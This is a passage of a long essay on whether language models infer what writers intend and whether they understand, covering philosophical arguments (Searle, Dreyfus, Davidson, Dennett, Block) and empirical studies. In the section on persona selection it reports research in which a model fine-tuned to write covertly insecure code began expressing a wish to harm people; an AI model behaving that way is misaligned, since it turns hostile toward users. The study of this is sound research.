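The theorem applies to the true probabilities, which nobody has. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that applying the test to four-word sentences by counting sentences in a collection of texts would take about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3's training data contained. Each further word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would need about $10^{17}$, or ten million times GPT-3's data. Counting is therefore impractical for most real sentences, and a model has to generalise instead.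 Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen doubted that the models of the time generalised well enough, partly because the test depends on $p(yy)$, the probability that somebody says the same thing twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that a model can estimate its probability badly and still predict ordinary text very well.

The theorem is a good reply to the claim that strings of words contain no evidence about literal meaning, but it shows much less about intent. Its proof assumes that all speakers have the same purpose, either to say something true or to inform briefly, rather than recovering that purpose from the text. It also averages over everything speakers might believe, so the result is a relation between two sentences of the language, not what a particular speaker had in mind.

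### What happened with real writers

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It distinguished entailment from its absence well above chance, and on general collections of sentence pairs it worked better in models that were better at prediction. But the test usually had to be read in reverse, because the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than others, whereas the theory implies that people avoid saying what they have already implied. The original version did better than the reversed one only for a few constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or".

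To find out why, Merrill, Wu and colleagues looked for sentences that followed from the five before them, in books, news, Wikipedia, online reviews and answers to questions. These made up about 0.2% to 1.9% of cases, depending on the source, whereas a speaker who always avoids redundancy should produce them no more than about once in 100,000 sentences. Many were repetitions, and others summed up or drew a conclusion. One reviewer complained that his beer had come with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon and not an orange, which gave no new fact about the beer but showed that he was annoyed.

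The models may therefore have learned how people write, including their habits of insisting and explaining, better than the theory described it. Merrill, Wu and colleagues caution that the models' errors in estimating probabilities could also have reversed the test. They also mention an erratum to the original theorem, because rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test. Even so, the results suggest that a model's predictions reflect some of the reasons people have for writing one sentence after another, but they do not show that a model works out which of those reasons a particular writer had.

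### When inferring an author pays

Training favors inferring something about an author only if the inference helps the model predict what the author writes next. In the `last_three` example, the mistake may be in the code or in the name. If the rest of the file would look the same either way, telling the two cases apart would not improve the model's predictions, so training would not push it to learn the difference. If programmers who leave old names in place also tend to leave out-of-date comments, the distinction would help the model predict those comments. But a model could learn that such comments go with old names without representing what anybody intended.

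The passer-by who wants the stranded car moved from his gate also has a motive that makes no difference to a predictor, as long as he says nothing else that depends on the gate. That motive might still matter a great deal to somebody trying to help him. Training a model to predict text also rewards it for expecting an author's mistakes, so a model that has correctly identified a programmer as careless may write careless code.

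Andreas's picture is also limited because it gives each document one author with a reasonably coherent state of mind. Much training text doesn't fit this. One programmer may have named the function `last_three` and another written its body. Lawyers for two companies may agree on a vague clause because neither side would accept a clear one, and a reader who assumes a single author with a definite aim will then find an intention that nobody had. Andreas acknowledges that training data include automatically generated text and text written with no particular communicative intention. He refers to the beliefs and intentions of a "hypothetical author", which seems the right description, because a model infers the sort of writer who would be likely to produce the text, whether or not there was one.

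A text with two authors is not always a problem, though. The record of a chess game has two, with opposite aims. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a language model trained on such records. A probe of its activations distinguished games in which White was weak (rated below 1550) from those in which White was strong (rated above 2050) much better than a probe of a network with random weights did. Inferring skill helps to predict moves because weak and strong players move differently, and the paper suggests that the model's estimate of skill influences its predictions. But every chess player is trying to win, so the model doesn't need to infer a player's purpose, only how well the player will pursue it.

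### Tests on larger models

Recent studies have asked what language models can tell about who wrote a piece of ordinary prose. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate copy of GPT-2 from scratch on the works of each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The researchers also used the method to confirm that R. P. Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, originally published under L. Frank Baum's name. These results show that knowing the author helps with prediction, but not that a single model trained on many people's writing infers who the author is.

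Developers often discuss this idea in terms of "personas". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Inferring these characteristics can make the speaker's text easier to predict, though the paper treats the idea that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas as a hypothesis. A persona also differs from an intent, because the same person, with the same values and style, may write one email to apologise and another to get a refund.

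Models seem to represent personas early in training and to use them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that OLMo-3, an open model, has directions in its activations that correspond to character traits after 0.22% of pretraining, and that most of these directions can still be used to steer the model after post-training. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on three smaller models, in which steering towards a direction for expertise raised the reading level of their output and steering away from it lowered the level. These results support Andreas's claim that such representations drive the output. They give weaker support to his claim that models infer them from a text, because the researcher chooses the trait in a steering experiment.

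When researchers ask models directly about an author, the results are mixed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes models' ability to infer facts about authors from their writing as well established, but finds that six leading models misjudged authors' ages and judged their own confidence poorly. The test used answers that ran against stereotypes about age. A model that has learned to predict the usual author should do badly on such a test, and is also most likely to misread the intentions of unusual writers.

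In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes of the models' activations could usually distinguish the two, but the models' answers did not reflect this and often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse on average. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own chat messages as AI-written and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%, though Opus's confidence ratings ranked the messages more accurately than its answers suggest.

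This is a reason not to judge what a model represents by asking it. It does not refute Andreas, who claims that inferred states affect how a model continues a text, not that the model can report them. But it is not strong evidence for him either, because Laubrock could also separate the texts with simple statistics about which words they contained. The probes may have picked up similar patterns, which would not require the model to have anything like an idea of the author.

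Asking a model to write as a particular person tests more directly how it uses what it infers. *PersonalBench* (2026) gave models samples of a person's writing and asked them to write more in the same style. The models picked up something distinctive about each author, since an automatic authorship test scored 0.918 at identifying which author each output was meant to imitate, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they could not write like any of the authors, as their outputs were less similar to the target author's real writing than different people's writing is to each other's.

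In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah restate Andreas's idea for current assistants, arguing that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The findings most relevant to intent come from experiments they cite, in which researchers trained a model to give insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. The model then began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same.

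Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what the code implies about its author. Somebody who secretly adds a security flaw probably means harm, whereas somebody who adds one on request is only doing as asked. If they are right, the effect of the training depended on the purpose behind the code and not just the code itself. A less interesting explanation is that the model learned to write insecure code only when asked, so the training did not affect its behaviour in other conversations. That explains why the second model stayed harmless, but not why the first became hostile. Marks and colleagues also cite work on GPT-4o that identified a feature in its activations which strengthened or weakened the hostile behaviour. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, as one would expect if training had made the model more like a type of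 person described in its earlier training data.

Their account is hard to test because they attribute many unhumanlike mistakes to the model's limited ability to play its part. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, then told the user it was incorrect, and then apologised. They suggest that the model was trying to portray an Assistant with inconsistent traits, but a similar explanation would fit almost any strange output. They are also unsure how fully their account explains assistants' behaviour. In its summary of the work, *persona selection model*, Anthropic adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make assistants less like the characters in their pretraining data. The argument from prediction would then explain less about how assistants interpret requests, and what post-training had rewarded would explain more.

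## Whether interpreting well is enough to count as understanding

Even if a language model worked out what people meant as reliably as a good human reader does, philosophers would still disagree about whether it understood them. John Searle argued that giving right answers is not enough for understanding, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that understanding rests on bodily and social know-how that computers lack. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett tied understanding much more closely to success in interpreting. All four developed their views long before chat assistants existed, so it isn't obvious which of their arguments apply to a system that learns from examples.

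### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, responded to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story never says so. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Searle accepted the use of such programs to study the mind, but he objected to what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it.

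Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him a script, a story and some questions, all in Chinese, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and passing other symbols back. He doesn't know what the texts are or that he is answering questions, but the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English. Since he does everything a computer would do if the rules were its program, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

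The man in Searle's room never gives a wrong answer, unlike Bender and Koller's octopus, which is found out when the bear appears. Searle therefore grants everything that a test of interpretation could show, so his argument is no reason to expect a model to misread anyone.

A common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If his opponents say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle replies that they are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only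 which squiggle follows which. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands things too.

Searle's answer needs the further premise that any understanding in the man would be the man's own, which his opponents deny. Without that premise, the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing in him understands it, just as his ignorance of how he keeps his balance doesn't show that nothing in him controls it. But his opponents have not shown that the system understands anything either. Their main evidence is that it gives good answers, and Searle is right that this begs the question, because he designed the example to ask whether good answers are enough.

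In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so its symbols have causal connections with real hamburgers. Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this and understands no more than before. The same reasoning would apply to a model that takes in photographs, which reach it as more numbers. But here too, the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the robot as a whole understands.

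Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards people as machines of a kind. He thinks that the brain's biology produces intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way thoughts are about things, and that other materials might produce it too. But he denies that running a program is enough to produce it, whether programmers wrote the rules or a training procedure arrived at them. A trained language model is a long series of calculations that a person could in principle carry out by hand, so if the argument works against Schank's programs, it works against language models too.

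### Know-how that nobody can list

Searle later argued, in *Intentionality* (1983), that a reader needs more than the words. He used the term "the Background" for the abilities, habits and skills that allow people to interpret anything at all but are not themselves interpretations or beliefs. One of his examples from this work and related writings is the verb "cut", which has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake". Somebody who runs a lawnmower over the cake, however, has not done what the speaker asked. The speaker could add a sentence ruling out lawnmowers, but the listener would have to interpret that sentence too, and the one after it. Searle concluded that interpretation has to stop at something that is not another interpretation, such as simply knowing how to cut a cake.

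Dreyfus had made a related case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He argued that people grasp what somebody means because having a body, having needs and growing up among other people give them a feel for what matters in a situation. Researchers at the time were trying to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules. Dreyfus thought this would never work, since the computer would need more rules to determine which facts were relevant, and then rules for applying those rules. In his introduction to the 1979 edition, he asked how Schank's restaurant program would handle questions such as whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. No one ever tells a child the answer, and a list of all such obvious facts would be endless.

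The argument against listing facts does not apply to a system that learns from examples. Nobody gives a language model a list of facts about restaurants, and what it learns by predicting text resembles a skill more than a list. Current models easily answer the question about the mouth and the ear. Searle's regress doesn't rule them out either. It shows that interpretation must rest on something other than further sentences, and a network's weights are not sentences. It doesn't show that this something has to be a body.

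According to *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026), Dreyfus thought networks that learn from examples also rest on a mistaken view of intelligence. In the 1992 edition, titled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he accepted that such networks remove the need to write down common sense. But any set of examples fits many generalisations, and he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and desires and had something like their bodies.

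Dreyfus's prediction about performance has not done well in its strong form. Language models have no bodies, yet they usually draw the expected conclusion about a burnt hamburger or a cake. Dreyfus seems to have underestimated how much of the human sense of relevance a system could pick up from what people with bodies write. Post-training adds to this by rewarding answers that people find appropriate. The prediction remains plausible for things that writers leave out because readers know them from using their hands, such as how dough feels when it is ready, though bakers try to describe even that.

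### Understanding as success in interpreting

Davidson began by asking what someone would need to know to interpret a speaker. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of the speaker's language and can observe only which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, and other speakers do the same, the interpreter has some evidence that the sentence means that it is raining.

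Whether Kurt holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes. If he says "Es regnet" on a dry day, he may be mistaken about the weather, or the sentence may mean something else. The interpreter therefore can't work out either Kurt's beliefs or the meanings of his sentences without already knowing the other. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that most of what a speaker believes is consistent and, by the interpreter's own standards, true, and then to look for meanings that fit this assumption.

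We do something similar in our own language. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson described a companion who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may have misjudged where the smaller mast stood, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. If he had a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently. A programmer who finds that `last_three` returns two items must similarly decide whether the code is wrong or its author used the name in an unusual way.

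Davidson held that interpretation requires charity, because without a background of agreement an interpreter would have no grounds for attributing any particular belief to the speaker, including a false one. He also held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means.

This theory requires the speaker to be reasonably consistent and right about most ordinary things. It also requires the interpreter to have beliefs, because applying charity means judging the speaker against the interpreter's own view of the world. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson added that having beliefs requires some grasp of the difference between true and false belief. In *Turing's Test* (1990), he objected to judging a machine by its typed answers alone, because they do not show how its words are connected with things. His work therefore only partly supports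 the view that right answers are enough. Interpreting may be all there is to understanding a speaker, but on his account it takes more than producing the output an interpreter would.

Dennett set a less demanding standard in *True Believers* (1981). He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physics, assume that it will work as its designer intended, or take what he called the intentional stance. This means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's move, for example, is to assume that it wants to win and work out the best move. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict in this way, reliably and over a wide range of situations, really has beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to discover inside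 it.

Searle had already argued against this kind of view. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle replied that a theory with this consequence is false. He argued that whether something has a mind must depend on the thing itself, because otherwise anyone could decide to treat hurricanes as having minds and people as lacking them.

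Dennett's example of a lectern answers part of this. Someone could correctly predict that a lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. But we already knew it would not move, so the description adds nothing. With people, the stance allows predictions that we could not realistically make in any other way, because it picks up a real pattern in what they do. So the observer does not decide which things have beliefs. But Dennett was willing to count thermostats as a very simple case, and he and Searle disagree about whether a theory of mind may have that consequence.

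On Dennett's view, a language model can take the intentional stance towards its user, and we can take it towards the model. To interpret a user, the model has to predict what someone with her aims would want, which requires knowing her situation. Now suppose the user can reliably predict what the model will do by assuming that it has grasped her purpose, even when she asks for unusual things or explains herself badly. Dennett then sees no further question about whether it has really understood her.

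### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block devised a counterexample to the idea that the capacity to respond sensibly is enough for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. People can type only so many words in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who store in a machine every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

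This machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers thought of every joke it makes. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, but only because he copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

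Block claims much less than Searle does. He needs only one way of producing sensible replies that does not count as intelligent, and he allows many that do. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He also says that if people built a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own and not its programmers'. One can therefore accept Block's argument and still think some programs understand.

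Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who takes the opposing view. According to Dummett, if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we would have as much right to attribute to it an implicit knowledge of what the language means as we have with a person, however different its mechanism. Someone who holds this view can reply to Block in several ways.

Dennett favoured the reply that nobody could ever build the machine. Suppose the judge makes thirty remarks and has only a thousand sentences to choose from each time. The programmers would need to prepare about $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ replies, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. So anything that does respond well to whatever people say must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations. This is a good reason to keep treating behaviour as evidence of understanding.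 But Block's claim was about what intelligence is, so it is enough that we can describe the machine coherently.

Another reply is to deny that the machine behaves intelligently. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. Block considers one possible shortcoming in that behaviour, which is that the machine can't discuss news from after the programmers finished recording. He answers that they could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years. The reply therefore needs some other difference in behaviour that the programmers could not remove by recording different conversations.

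An interpretivist could also say that the machine's replies show successful interpretation, but that the programmers did the interpreting in advance. That seems right, but it concedes Block's main point, because credit for the interpretation then depends on where the replies came from.

Language models differ from Block's machine because they answer requests that nobody has made before, and their weights could not store a reply to each. But in some cases a model may come close to looking up a stored reply. If a hundred tutorials contained `last_three` with the same bug and the same repair, a model might reproduce the repair without interpreting what this programmer wanted. Researchers can check for this by changing the surrounding code so that the familiar repair would be wrong. The result would help show whether the model is intelligent on Block's view, but would make no difference on Searle's.

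### Whether a model's own words mean anything

The latest version of this dispute is about whether what models write has literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it doesn't, and they begin with ambiguous sentences. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she mistakes a sports bat for the animal, while everyone else can see what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false, even though the others naturally took her to mean the sports bat. They conclude that her intention helps determine what she said.

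Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same thing with pronouns and with words such as "tall". A five-year-old boy of 130 cm is tall for his age but short for a human being, and only the speaker's intention determines which comparison is meant. They then extend the argument to all words. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so its user must intend to follow the conventions of a particular one. This intention can be implicit, as it is in children who have no idea what a convention is. They argue that a model lacks even an implicit intention of this kind, because training has taught it only how tokens tend to follow one another.

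Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: what chatbots write is meaningful, writing is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose book Stone and Stojnić discuss, reject the third, because they think ChatGPT has intentions and is a cognitive agent on a par with humans. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, denying that meaning requires intentions for either people or chatbots.

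Stone and Stojnić use slips of the tongue as part of their evidence. Someone who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "rats". The sentence is then false but still meaningful, and "rats" still means rats. Stone and Stojnić hold that a speaker has used a word if the process that produces speech selected it from the speaker's mental vocabulary, even if the speaker did not intend it. The word in that vocabulary has a history going back through other speakers. They think that models also acquire words from people who used them and select among those words when writing, so the models' output has its ordinary meaning. In the same way, a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to obey the rules of chess.

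Sita's use of "bat" fits both accounts, because she intended and selected the word for the animal. The slip favours Stone and Stojnić, because the speaker selected a word he did not intend. If "rats" can keep its meaning despite the speaker's intention, intending to use a word can't be what gives it that meaning on each occasion. This doesn't show that a language could exist if nobody had ever intended anything, but Stone and Stojnić don't need that claim.

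The two papers also disagree about how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the first step, when the model looks up the token. In later steps, the model combines each token's vector with those of the tokens around it. Stone and Stojnić cite studies of BERT which found that the resulting vectors differ between senses of a word.

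They also make an argument that does not depend on vectors, about an imagined community that writes exactly the texts we write but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, so they conclude that its output cannot be sensitive to meaning. But people who meant different things would normally write different things, because their words are about a world that affects them. The example removes this connection between meaning and text by keeping every text the same. On Andreas's view, models can learn about writers because of that connection.

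### The model as reader

This dispute is about the model as a speaker. Stone and Stojnić do not claim that a chatbot means anything by what it writes, and they explicitly avoid assuming that it understands the user's state of mind. They deliberately set a low standard for meaningful output. In one hypothetical case, a mindless program finds relevant passages in other texts and combines them using simple paraphrases. They count its output as meaningful English, but that is no reason to think the program worked out what its user wanted.

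One of Stone and Stojnić's examples also shows how much a reader can miss by stopping at the meaning of the words. Dr. X wants Mary to have her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, which says four, points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven. They use the case to show that the doctor's words had a public meaning, and that the nurse can fairly say she followed his instructions. But the nurse missed what he intended, and only someone who knew about the watch or the rooms could have seen that he meant something else.

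Stone and Stojnić make a similar point about "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though the sentence would make better sense if it referred to Thatcher. They conclude that a convention of English, not charity, determines what the pronoun refers to. If they are right, a reader who wants to know whom the speaker had in mind may have to set the convention aside and use charity, because the more firmly convention fixes a sentence's meaning, the more easily that meaning can differ from what the speaker meant.

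Hattiangadi and Schoubye do say that models cannot interpret other people's intentions. They contrast how Sita and a model answer a question about getting from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita thinks about the two places and remembers which train runs between them. The model breaks the question into tokens, performs calculations on vectors and chooses a likely next token. This description of the model is accurate, but it doesn't show that the model differs from Sita in the way they claim, because a description of her neurons would not mention Jackson Heights either. Researchers have to examine the vectors to find out whether they carry information about the places, or about what the questioner wants.

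Forming communicative intentions is also different from modelling other people's, as Baggio and Murphy pointed out. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that when a chatbot writes that bats can fly, there is no fact about which kind of bat it means, and readers merely pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence. But a person who types a request does mean something by it, so the model can interpret it correctly or incorrectly. The model can also act on the request, for example by changing the 2 in `last_three` to a 3. That change either fits what the author wanted or does not, even if the accompanying explanation means nothing.

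The argument about speakers applies to readers mainly through Davidson, who thought that only a creature with beliefs can interpret anyone. If models have no beliefs, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest, he would not count them as interpreters, however appropriate their responses were. Dennett would take the same responses, if they were varied enough, as grounds for saying that the models had beliefs.

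### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are at least partly about facts. Researchers have tested the claim that a word has one vector whatever it means, and the results contradicted it. They could test Dreyfus's prediction about bodies by comparing how models handle requests that depend on physical experience with how they handle others. They could also test the suspicion that a model is only repeating familiar answers. Evidence is relevant even to Dennett's view, because a model that seemed to grasp its users' purposes but failed whenever they changed their wording would not be reliably predictable in the way he required.

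No test of a model's answers could settle the dispute with Searle, since he assumed that the answers would be perfect. He called it an empirical question whether materials other than brains could produce understanding, but he gave no way to tell when they had. Fenoglio rules out such tests more explicitly. He thinks that to mean something is to take on commitments for which other people can hold one responsible. He considers this a position within a human practice rather than an ability, so he says that no evidence about behaviour could show that a model occupies it. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

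Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, but he was impatient with quibbles about the word because he needed only clear cases, such as that he understood English and his adding machine understood nothing. Language models are not a clear case. A human colleague who understands a request normally interprets it correctly, has beliefs about it, is conscious of what it says and can be held responsible for misreading it. Because these usually go together in people, we have never had to decide which of them the word "understand" requires. If a model interprets requests correctly but lacks some of the others, Searle and Dennett could agree about everything it does and still disagree about whether it understands.

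## How much of the intent is in the words and how much in the context

Bender and Koller treated whether text carries intent as a yes-or-no question. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) ask how much of the intent the words carry. They consider how uncertain a speaker's meaning remains after someone reads the words, and how much of that uncertainty the context could remove. Their answer uses information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

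### Measuring what the words leave open

Suppose a manager texts a colleague, "Send the report to Alex." There are two reports, a draft and a final version, and two people called Alex, one in sales and one in legal, so the message has four possible readings. In Cheng and Cotterell's notation, $M$ is the speaker's intended meaning, $U$ is the utterance, and $C$ is the context, which includes the earlier conversation.

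Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If each meaning $m$ has probability $p(m)$, the entropy is

$$H(M) = -\sum_m p(m) \log_2 p(m)$$

Four equally likely readings have an entropy of 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to choose between them, one about the report and one about Alex. The entropy is lower if some readings are more likely than others, and zero if only one is possible.

$H(M \mid U)$ is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains, on average, after reading the utterance. $H(M \mid U, C)$ is what remains if the reader also knows the context. The difference between them, written $I(M; C \mid U)$, is the information that the context adds to the words. So

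$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

Context removes some of the uncertainty that the words leave, and the rest remains. If the manager and her colleague have just been talking about Alex in legal, the context supplies one of the 2 bits, but the other bit, about which report she wants, remains. Cheng and Cotterell assume that the uncertainty remaining in context is generally small, since people usually understand each other.

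### The ceiling

Let $p$ be the probability that a reader recovers the intended meaning from the utterance alone, and let $|\mathcal{M}|$ be the number of possible meanings. Cheng and Cotterell prove that

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of the yes-or-no question of whether the reader is right. Since $p$ appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality.

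The formula comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result. Suppose the colleague guesses and the manager then tells him what she meant. She first says whether he was right, which gives him $H_2(p)$ bits on average. If he was wrong, she also says which of the other $|\mathcal{M}| - 1$ readings was correct, which takes at most $\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)$ bits. He then has no uncertainty left, so he cannot have started with more than $H_2(p) + (1-p)\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)$ bits. Rearranging this gives the ceiling.

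When the words leave all four readings equally likely, $H(M \mid U)$ is 2. Since $\log_2 3$ is about 1.585, the colleague can be right at most 25% of the time, which is the same as guessing.

Now suppose the manager always says which report she wants, as in "Send the draft to Alex." Across all her messages she might still want any of four things, but each message narrows them to two equally likely ones. The colleague can then be right at most half the time, yet the formula gives an upper limit of about 81%. It uses only the amount of uncertainty, which is now 1 bit, and ignores how that uncertainty is distributed. The entropy is also 1 bit when one reading has a probability of 81% and the other three have about 6% each. Somebody who always chose the most likely reading would then be right 81% of the time, so the formula's limit has to be at least that high.

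The theorem holds for any representation computed from the utterance, including the activations of a perfect model trained on unlimited text, because no computation on the message can reveal which Alex the manager meant. A second theorem extends the result to continuous meanings such as colours, where a reader succeeds by guessing within a chosen distance of the intended meaning.

### The experiments

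Cheng and Cotterell first invented small languages in which they knew every probability. In the simplest ones, some symbols had one fixed meaning, while others gave no information on their own but fully determined the meaning when combined with the context, like a coded message and its key. Networks given only the symbols stayed below the ceiling, and did better in languages that used the symbols with fixed meanings more often.

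Cheng and Cotterell then turned to Mandarin, in which speakers often leave out a pronoun that the listener can work out. After dinner with a friend, someone can ask "Have chewing gum?" and mean "Do you have chewing gum?" The data were 904,996 short television subtitles, of which 20.3% dropped the pronoun. They trained small networks on the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters to predict which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. None of the models reached the ceiling of about 0.93 (the paper gives 0.93 in a figure and 0.94 in the text), and they hardly improved on a simple baseline of 0.85, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I".

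These scores look high only because most of the subtitles contain the pronoun. The baseline gets only a quarter of the dropped pronouns right. The ceiling may also be too low for these models, because Cheng and Cotterell appear to have calculated it from just 13 possible forms, the 12 pronouns and a gap, and ignored the rest of the sentence. The models were given the whole sentence, which can only reduce the uncertainty. Still, the experiment suggests that the other words in a short subtitle gave these fairly small models little help. Cheng and Cotterell say larger models might do better.

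The other test used a game in which two people see the same three colour chips and one describes a target chip to the other. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, and measured how closely a model could locate the target colour from the description alone. For one choice of acceptable distance, the ceiling was 0.70, and every model again scored below it. The ceiling is an estimate based on how well a language model's activations predicted the colour, so it may be too low if a better predictor could extract more information from the words.

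The game still illustrates well what context does. "Darkish red" covers many shades, but the listener only had to choose between three chips, and the speaker could be vague because both knew this. The model had to find the shade without seeing the chips.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem limits how well anyone can interpret an utterance without its context, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests about what a system can learn from large collections of text. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as context, but for a language model it is just more text. A chat assistant that receives "Send the report to Alex" after twenty messages about Alex in legal has much of the context that the sentence alone lacks. Most sentences in the training data also appear alongside other sentences. One could apply the theorem to the whole prompt instead of the last message,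 but there would usually be less uncertainty left and a higher limit on how well the prompt could be interpreted. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to future work.

The result also applies to people, as did Merrill and colleagues' theorem about assertions. A person who found the manager's message on a lost phone would face the same 25% ceiling as a machine. Neither could tell from `last_three` alone whether its name or its body was wrong, though a note in the project's files might show which.

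The ceiling also assumes that the reader knows how likely each meaning is, given the words. Real readers often don't know this, and may do much worse than the ceiling for reasons other than missing context.

None of this is evidence that words carry no usable information about intent. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that models sometimes succeed at interpreting speakers because the words and the intended meanings are closely related. On their account, Bender and Koller's octopus would fail on some messages and not on others, depending on how much of each message's meaning came from the situation on the islands.

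### Context that can be written down

A long prompt helps only with the context that somebody has put into it. Earlier messages and documents are already text, so a user can paste them in. Facts about the situation, such as which Alex works in legal, usually take only a sentence to state, but somebody has to realise that they matter. When Dr. X told the nurse to give Mary her medication in two hours, mentioning that his watch had stopped would have cleared up part of the confusion, but he didn't know it had stopped.

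Tone of voice is harder to write down. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) measured how much a transcript loses, using the same kind of calculation as Cheng and Cotterell. They trained one set of models to classify sentences from recordings and another from the words alone, then compared how much each reduced the uncertainty. The recordings carried more than ten times as much information as the words about sarcasm and emotion, but only 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence was a question, because English word order usually shows this.

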